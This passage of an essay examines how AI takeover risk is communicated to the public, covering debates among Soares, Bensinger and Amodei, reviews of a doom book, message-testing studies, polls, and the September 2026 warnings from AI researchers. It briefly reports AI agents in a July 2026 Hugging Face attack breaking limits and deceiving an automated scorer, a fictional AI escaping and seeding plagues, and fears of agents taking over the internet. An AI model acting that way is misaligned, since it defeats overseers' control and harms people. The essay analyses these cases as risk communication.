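Bensinger's other complaint is that Amodei and his company understate the danger. When an interviewer asked for a number, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Bensinger says nobody outside the field has any idea what that means. It could mean a deep recession or the death of everyone. He sees a "candor gap" between the frightening passages of Amodei's essay and what Anthropic usually tells the public, and he thinks critics should weight each statement by how hard the company tries to get people to see it. That standard seems right, because although the essay discusses AI exterminating humanity and says the situation might be the most serious national security threat in a century, far more people see a product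 announcement than read a very long essay.

People on both sides of this dispute caricature their opponents. Bensinger summarised the views of Amodei and others sarcastically, with his own criticisms built in, and later apologised and called the wording sloppy.

### Starting from familiar harms

A speaker can also begin with a danger the audience already accepts, such as fraud or terrorism, and bring up takeover later or not at all. Bensinger quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are hard to make policy about because they are abstract and distant, so it may be best to address "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Officials can act on a danger they can see without first being persuaded about superintelligence, and the inspectors and reporting rules they create may be useful later.

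Soares thinks this is a grave mistake for anyone whose real fear is superintelligence. It uses up the few minutes an official has to spare and confuses people who are trying to understand the situation. It can also make enemies of people who agree about superintelligence but dislike rules on lesser matters. He thinks listeners often sense that a speaker is holding something back. A campaigner who talks only about bioweapons this year may also be less credible next year when warning that everyone will die.

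Both sides cite SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters, some of whom were his friends, to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. They did not, and the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. One drafter concluded that the bill had still been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry. He asks why supporters who really believed everyone might die would request annual reports, but concedes that the veto fits both explanations. Shlegeris thinks a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass, and that even the weak one would have reduced the risk of a takeover.

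Soares thought the bill barely hinted at the danger, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, call its framing "distinctly alarmist." They point to its language about catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any yet known. Mild wording may not win over people who already know and dislike the idea behind it.

Starting from a familiar harm works best when that harm is evidence for what the speaker fears. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty face-recognition software is a serious injustice, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems will seek power. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant because AI agents broke clear limits in pursuit of a goal. Since that summer, speakers have been able to start from real events that lead directly to the question of takeover.

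### Leaving takeover out

Some critics think responsible speakers should not lead with takeover. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that the real threat from AI is what it already does. They listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay workers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). Critics kept making this objection despite the rapid progress of the following year. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI (*Bernie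 Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, 2026).

Critics also say that such warnings flatter the industry by implying that its products are powerful enough to end the world. Bender called the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

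Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out the distraction argument in premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
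- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush of development increased the fear. More money might also pay for work on both present and future harms. The executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside many academics and others who had no product to sell. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these objections for themselves.

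Alexander's shorter reply is that superintelligence and some other problem could both be dangerous. This is logically correct, but the distraction argument is about limited attention. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence counts against the simplest version, in which individuals who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The version about institutions is plausible, because a regulator whose forty staff spend the year testing for rogue agents will not have time to inspect hiring software.

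Bareis and colleagues argue for shifting attention from the worst imaginable outcomes to how AI is being built into society now. They found escalating rhetoric and a good deal of speculation in the papers they reviewed, some of which treat machine consciousness as the point at which people lose control. Those papers deserve the criticism, but the main argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on consciousness. The advice from Bareis and colleagues is also useful to people who fear a takeover, because whether an AI system could gain power depends on which networks, companies and public services already rely on it.

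The distraction argument is therefore most useful for deciding when to bring up takeover. A speaker at a meeting about police software, for example, should stay on that subject. The argument does not help anyone judge how likely a takeover is, and a person who thinks the chance is 10% should still say so when an audience asks what worries them most.

### What puts readers off

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are good evidence of what alienates readers, because reviewers who share the authors' worry and reviewers who ridicule it made several of the same complaints.

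One criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was that it sounded too certain. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts it above 95%, according to the magazine Arc. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls such confidence premature because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed, or how the world will change before superhuman AI arrives. Kraus also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the writing but objects that the book keeps switching between the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and the claim in its title, which doesn't specify any techniques. The newsletter Changing Lanes, in its *Book Review*, parodied the book with a sage who warns an adventurer about a djinn, cannot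 answer his questions, and keeps repeating that the outcome is certain.

Readers also noticed the book's contempt for people who disagree. Collier, who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, thought it implied that most other safety researchers are idiots. The book compares the more hopeful ones to alchemists. Collier replies that these researchers respect the problem but expect AI to improve more gradually, which would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. Insulting them instead of explaining their view hides the disagreement that a newcomer most needs to understand.

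The newsletter Transformer, in its *Book Review*, called the core argument fairly intuitive but the prose smug and tortuous. The book mentions technical ideas such as model distillation without explaining them properly, then spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. Its chapters open with parables. These talk "both down and up to the reader", according to a review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), though Alexander found them cute. He was less happy with the book's long story about Sable, an AI that escapes, secretly starts a plague of cancers and then gains computing power by helping to find cures. Each twist gives readers another chance to dismiss the whole idea as crazy.

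The demands were the other obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI, and a treaty that countries would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Transformer's reviewer thought they had put this in the most shocking way possible, since the threat of force implicitly backs all international agreements. Alexander would have said only that the treaty would follow the usual arms-control playbook. But he also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would support bombing a rogue state's data centres even if it threatened nuclear war in response. Someone who heard only about "the usual playbook" could agree to the treaty without knowing that it meant accepting that risk.

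Hostile reviewers wrote more about the authors. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, calls Yudkowsky "not a serious person" and dwells on his Harry Potter fan fiction, his admirers and his grief for his brother. Watkins also says he cannot tell readers whether AI will one day kill us all, so the review doesn't help them judge that claim, but it does show how a colourful advocate gives critics something other than the argument to write about. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* at least attacks the reasoning, which it calls a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

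The basic worry can be explained without parables or insults. Alexander argues in a few plain sentences from the difficulty of giving AI specific goals to the chance that AI will displace humans, as humans displaced less intelligent animals. Readers can dispute each sentence directly.

Certainty is harder to remove than the other features, because it is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. An explainer can present the worry as a serious possibility, but shouldn't tell an audience that the book presents it that way.

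### When softening or alarm misleads

A simple test of honesty is whether listeners leave knowing how likely the speaker thinks a takeover is, even if they disagree. The speaker can check by asking one of them afterwards, "What chance do you think I would give this?" If the speaker's estimate is 10% and the listener answers "practically none" or "nearly certain", the talk misled that listener, even if every sentence in it was true.

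Soares similarly proposes checking whether speakers have plainly stated the central problem and how dire they think it is. He distinguishes this from causing as much concern as possible. His test mainly guards against understatement, while asking the listener also catches exaggeration.

Whether a sentence passes depends on who says it:

| Sentence | Honest from someone who | Misleading from someone who |
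|---|---|---|
| "It's very unlikely, but so terrible that we should prepare" | Puts the risk at 1% | Puts it at 50% and wants to seem reasonable |
| "This will kill everyone unless we stop it" | Is nearly certain of that | Puts the risk at 10% and wants to wake people up |
| "This is a long-term risk" | Expects the dangerous systems in thirty years | Thinks they could arrive in two |
| "Leading scientists fear extinction" | Means that they give it a real chance | Wants listeners to think they expect it |

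Bensinger makes the third row's complaint about Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be only one or two years away. The last row is a risk for Soares. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates don't, which is a good answer to someone who thinks only cranks are worried. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of those laureates, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, so citing him cannot support an estimate above 95%.

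A single risk estimate can also mislead when the risk depends on what people do. Suppose a speaker thinks the risk is 40% if companies carry on as they are and 5% if governments step in, and considers the two equally likely. The speaker's overall estimate is 22.5%, but a listener who hears only that figure won't learn that nearly all of the danger comes from companies carrying on as they are. Soares says that people who are hopeful because they expect humanity to change course should still say where the present course leads.

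Speakers need the same care when describing what they want. One commenter on his essay, who puts the risk at about 25%, would not simply say that AI development should stop, because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end but did not foresee what would replace it. Another commenter observed that people with this view often tell outsiders that they favour continuing with safeguards, and leave out that they would prefer everyone to stop if it could be done well. That preference may be the most important thing for the audience to know.

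Tone can cause readers to miss a plain statement of concern. In a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that he thought the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger concluded from the review that MacAskill was not too worried and thought alignment was going well. Shlegeris told him this was wrong. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 5%, considered that far too high, and thought the AI companies were reckless. In a discussion that followed, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said Bensinger had misunderstood him, but he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review had a "missing mood". He added that the current situation was crazy and that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

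Bensinger had read carelessly, but he works on this subject full time, so a general audience would be more likely to make the same mistake. MacAskill could have prevented it without sounding more certain of disaster. A sentence such as "I think we will probably avoid this, and the chance that we won't frightens me" expresses both how likely disaster is and how worrying that likelihood is.

The test measures only honesty, so Yudkowsky passes it if his listeners learn that he is 99.5% sure, even if he is wrong. Listeners therefore also need to hear what the estimate is based on and that informed people disagree with it. Speakers without a firm estimate should make that clear. If someone says the risk is between 1% and 20% and the audience remembers "about 10%", the audience is more confident in the number than the speaker is.

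## What tests of messages on the public have found

Soares and Amodei both give confident advice about tone, but neither reports testing it on ordinary listeners. Other people's tests of messages about AI risk seem to contradict one another. In one test, extinction ranked last of six themes. In another, a single evening's talk raised people's estimates of the risk. Large majorities tell pollsters they want AI kept under control, but few name AI among the issues that matter most to them.

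### Believing, worrying and acting

Someone can think AI will probably cause human extinction (belief) and still feel little anxiety about it (concern). The same person might vote on the cost of living, tell a pollster that the government should test AI models, and never sign a petition about AI. These are separate measures, and a message can change one without changing the others. Politicians pay most attention to salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important.

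*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the widest gap between thinking extinction from AI is likely and treating AI as a top issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI.

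The figures show that persuading people of the danger doesn't automatically make it a political priority. That doesn't mean they don't care. Someone can care a great deal about an issue and still rank two others above it. A person who expects extinction in the distant future, or who sees no candidate offering to prevent it, also has good reason to vote on something else.

### Choosing between messages

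The main evidence against leading with extinction comes from a test of what would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans were shown 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

They used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. In its simplest form, a message's score is

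Score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

A score of 0 means people picked the message as best and worst equally often. The method stops people from rating everything highly, which they tend to do when they judge messages one at a time.

The scores are also relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero whether all 18 would prompt people to contact their representatives or none would. Suppose 50% of people would sign a petition about jobs and 48% would sign one about extinction. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more motivating, it would win every time the two appeared together, just as it would if nobody would sign the extinction petition. The method also doesn't measure whether people believe the messages.

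Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but this overstates the results, in which it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

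Three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental-health theme, which was about zero without it. Better or worse wording could have changed the score for existential risk too. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect their own job risk to political action, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. This fits poorly with the high score for jobs and is a reason to doubt that the messages people choose in a survey predict what they will do.

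The paper's stated purpose is to find out how to get the public to demand regulation. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and it draws heavily on the foundation's earlier research. The paper's explanation for the poor result for extinction is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. It says it has no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI.

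Polls of concern find that people worry about losing control of AI about as much as they worry about its effect on jobs. In a Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Extinction falls behind only when people have to choose what would make them act. That ranking is more useful to a campaigner with room for one message on a leaflet than to someone explaining the takeover argument to an audience that has come to hear it.

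### How far an argument moves people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes four small polls that tested whether reading an argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. They estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 65% kept the same number, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

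The researchers presented one of the eleven arguments as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking an audience whether an argument was compelling therefore reveals very little about whether it changed their estimates.

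When the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Forty people are too few to settle much, but a balanced account may well leave an audience less worried than a one-sided one, and that is no reason to omit the counterarguments. People also gave much lower estimates when they pressed buttons for ranges, one of which was "under 1%", than when they chose a number in other ways.

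AI Impacts calls the study "small and scrappy". Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so a repeat of the study could easily produce a different ranking of the arguments.

Kestin and Soares found a larger shift at the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, although the median rose more than the mean.

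| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people. The pattern among everyone else is clearer, but newcomers may have moved most because the argument was new to them and good, or because people without settled views tend to follow whoever is speaking. In the second case, a sceptic could have moved them just as far the other way. There was no comparison group to help decide between these explanations. The audience had also chosen to come, and answered the second survey just after hearing the book's co-author. Soares and Kestin, who studied the event, had also been its speaker and moderator.

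### Who gives the warning, and what they point to

In AI Impacts' study, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising respondents' estimates of the risk, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. Respondents read that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction, but the median respondent had already said 11%. A commenter suggested that the argument did badly because many respondents learned from it that experts were less worried than they were.

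Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, so researchers can see which lines persuade them or put them off.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future risks that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to them.

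The result is promising, but the test was weak. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the scores, or name the client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. The summary also says the model engaged in "deception". A script explaining that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer might have horrified fewer people.

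Polls help explain why executives make poor messengers, since people can think a warning is sincere and still not trust the person giving it. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

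None of these studies tested the same message with different speakers. They can't show whether an independent scientist or a retired general would do better than an executive, or whether any speaker would do better than a well-explained incident.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the largest and most careful of the message experiments. They ran three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their predictions in advance.

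The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential risk, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

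The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop. People in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

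This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about biased software. But people rated each risk separately, so they could give both a high score. A forced-choice test would have shown which they put first. They also answered right after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

### What voters say they want

Support for AI rules was already broad before the attack on Hugging Face. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10–11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%.

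A headline that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would therefore be accurate but badly misleading. Support for a local ban on data centres also depended on the alternative, falling from 57% when it was a data centre with no AI rules to 38% when it came with safety requirements.

The most quotable figures come from simpler questions:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.
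- 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and these statements didn't require them to give anything up. The off-switch question didn't say how the switch would work or what it would cost. The question about Congress combined two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it had no good way to answer. These results show that voters don't object to controls in principle, but they show much less about what voters would accept in exchange.

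Conditions in a question also limit what its answers show. Half of Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". This is weak evidence of how likely they think harm is if companies do use safeguards. The Institute's campaigning is a reason to read its questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers.

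In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a speaker who wins an audience's support for a safety-testing bill shouldn't assume that the audience also accepts the takeover argument.

### Polls after the summer's incidents

By September 2026, large majorities were telling pollsters they were worried:

| Pollster and date | Question | Answer |
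|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | How big is the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
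| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Which worries you more? | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous AI agents |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The Argument's 27% from June and Politico's figures don't show that belief in extinction soared over the summer, because the questions were too different to compare. Thinking extinction likely is a much stronger view than seeing a moderate risk that AI could eventually destroy humanity. Similarly, 73% concern doesn't mean that 73% expect a takeover, since people can be very concerned about an unlikely danger, as a parent might be about a one-in-a-thousand danger to a child.

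Questions that pollsters repeat are better evidence of change. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March despite a summer of break-ins and warnings. Gallup (2026), however, found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

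Much of the long-term change has been among liberals. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

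Democrats and Republicans differ less on regulating AI than on trusting it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. A conservative audience may therefore doubt the danger more than the need for regulation.

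Stopping AI development is less popular than slowing it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered several options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Politico found 48% support for a pause, but its question didn't offer slowing down, which some of those people might have preferred.

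These September polls came within weeks of the public warnings from AI leaders. They can't show whether the concern lasted.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What people did | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Picked the most and least motivating of four messages | Relative willingness to act | Extinction came last of six themes |
| AI Impacts | Gave a probability before and after one written argument | Belief | Up about 1 point |
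| Kestin and Soares | Gave a probability before and after an hour's event | Belief, among people who chose to come | Up 6 points |
| Engagious | Reacted to a script as they heard it | Whether a message sounds convincing | An incident worked where executives' warnings had failed |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rated risks separately after reading headlines | Belief and perceived impact | Fear of catastrophe rose; concern about present harms held up |
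| AI Policy Institute | Chose between policies | Policy support | Most wanted mandatory standards |
| Jain | Said whether extinction was likely and named two top issues | Belief and salience | Many believed it; few ranked it |

Hardly any of these results contradict each other. An hour's talk can make people think extinction is more likely, even if they would still rather sign a petition about jobs. The only real discrepancy is that the Harvard event had a larger effect than a written argument, which had a tiny one. The event's length, its audience and a persuasive speaker could all account for the difference.

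The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, and Trippenbach and colleagues were all done before AI agents had attacked a real company on their own initiative. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction fails as a message partly because nobody has experienced anything like it. They contrast it with nuclear war, which the 1983 television film *The Day After* could make vivid to an audience that knew about Hiroshima. If they are right, a real incident should make warnings about takeover more effective, as Engagious found in August. Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that extinction does worst may therefore be out of date, though their reasoning has held up fairly well.

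### A better experiment

A better test would randomly assign a representative sample to five groups. One would read about something unrelated, like the music decoy. The others would read an abstract argument for takeover risk, an accurate account of the Hugging Face attack, the same account from a named AI executive, or the same account followed by a sceptic's reply. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the incident from that of the messenger, which Engagious could not do. It would also show how much of the effect remains after people read the sceptic's reply.

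Everyone would then say how likely they think a takeover is, how much it worries them, where AI ranks among their top issues, and which policies they would support at a stated cost. They would also have the chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition. The researchers would ask again a month later, because an effect that fades in a week is of little use.

Few people take real action, so the groups have to be large. Suppose 5% of people sign after the unrelated text and 7% sign after one of the messages. The researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, or 11,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly as many.

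Believers and sceptics should write the texts together and publish their predictions before the test, so that neither side can choose the wording or the outcome that suits it. They should also check that readers understood the text, because the message that scores best might be the one that misled people most. They can do this by asking readers what happened in the incident, what it does not prove, and how likely the writer thinks a takeover is.

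## How the warnings of September 2026 were received

The public's largest exposure to talk of AI extinction began on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. This exposure was not part of an experiment and had no comparison group.

### Five days of warnings

Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people developing AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit this fear in private.

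His argument was narrower than those lines suggest. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, not that it was fake. Researchers who see the danger carry on because they fear a competitor will move faster, he argued. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

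The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). A view means that the post appeared on a screen, so fewer people than that read it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

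His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that senior staff are generally the most worried. He also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems toward better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

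Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was just joining the board of its non-profit foundation. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Hubinger gave a probability of extinction, whereas Christiano described mass death as a possible result of losing control.

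On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

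Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
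3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises but would not in itself slow anything down. Amodei also overstated part of his evidence when he called the agents' targets unrelated to their task. Wijk and colleagues had found that nearly all the agents they examined joined the attack to learn about the scorer.

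Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that weekend that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing did not mean stopping, ABC7 reported. That wording was too vague for anyone to judge whether a company had complied. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

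### What "10%" meant inside and outside the laboratories

Estimates like Hubinger's had circulated among AI researchers for years. Axios attributed the public reaction to a difference in how people understood such numbers. Inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most other people heard a safety alarm. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

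The comparison explains the alarm well, but it can mislead people about what the 10% means. An aircraft engineer has test results and crash records, so a 10% failure rate would suggest a known fault. Hubinger has no such records. Someone in his position might think there is an 80% chance that alignment will prove manageable, with a 1% risk of extinction if it does and a 46% risk if it doesn't. The weighted average is 10%, although the risk is not close to 10% in either case.

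This doesn't make the public's reaction foolish. Passengers would not feel safer on learning that the engineer's figure came from ignorance, and no regulator would treat an incalculable risk of crashing as a reason to approve an aircraft. Whether the figure reflects ignorance matters more for deciding what to do next. If research could reveal which of the two possibilities was true, the estimate would move to 1% or 46%, which is a good reason to find out before building the system.

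The time span also changed as people repeated the figure. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but paddo summarized it as "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade was circulating alongside Hubinger's number, which made the mistake easy.

### Missing evidence and missing advice

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific, correctable negligence. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that the public didn't already know. Forlini (2026) quoted both critics in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, largely agreed with them, and asked for emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

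Coxon's account supports Krietzberg. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mainly about taking part in the race at all. He could make that argument without leaked documents, but readers who saw the word "whistleblower" would reasonably expect some.

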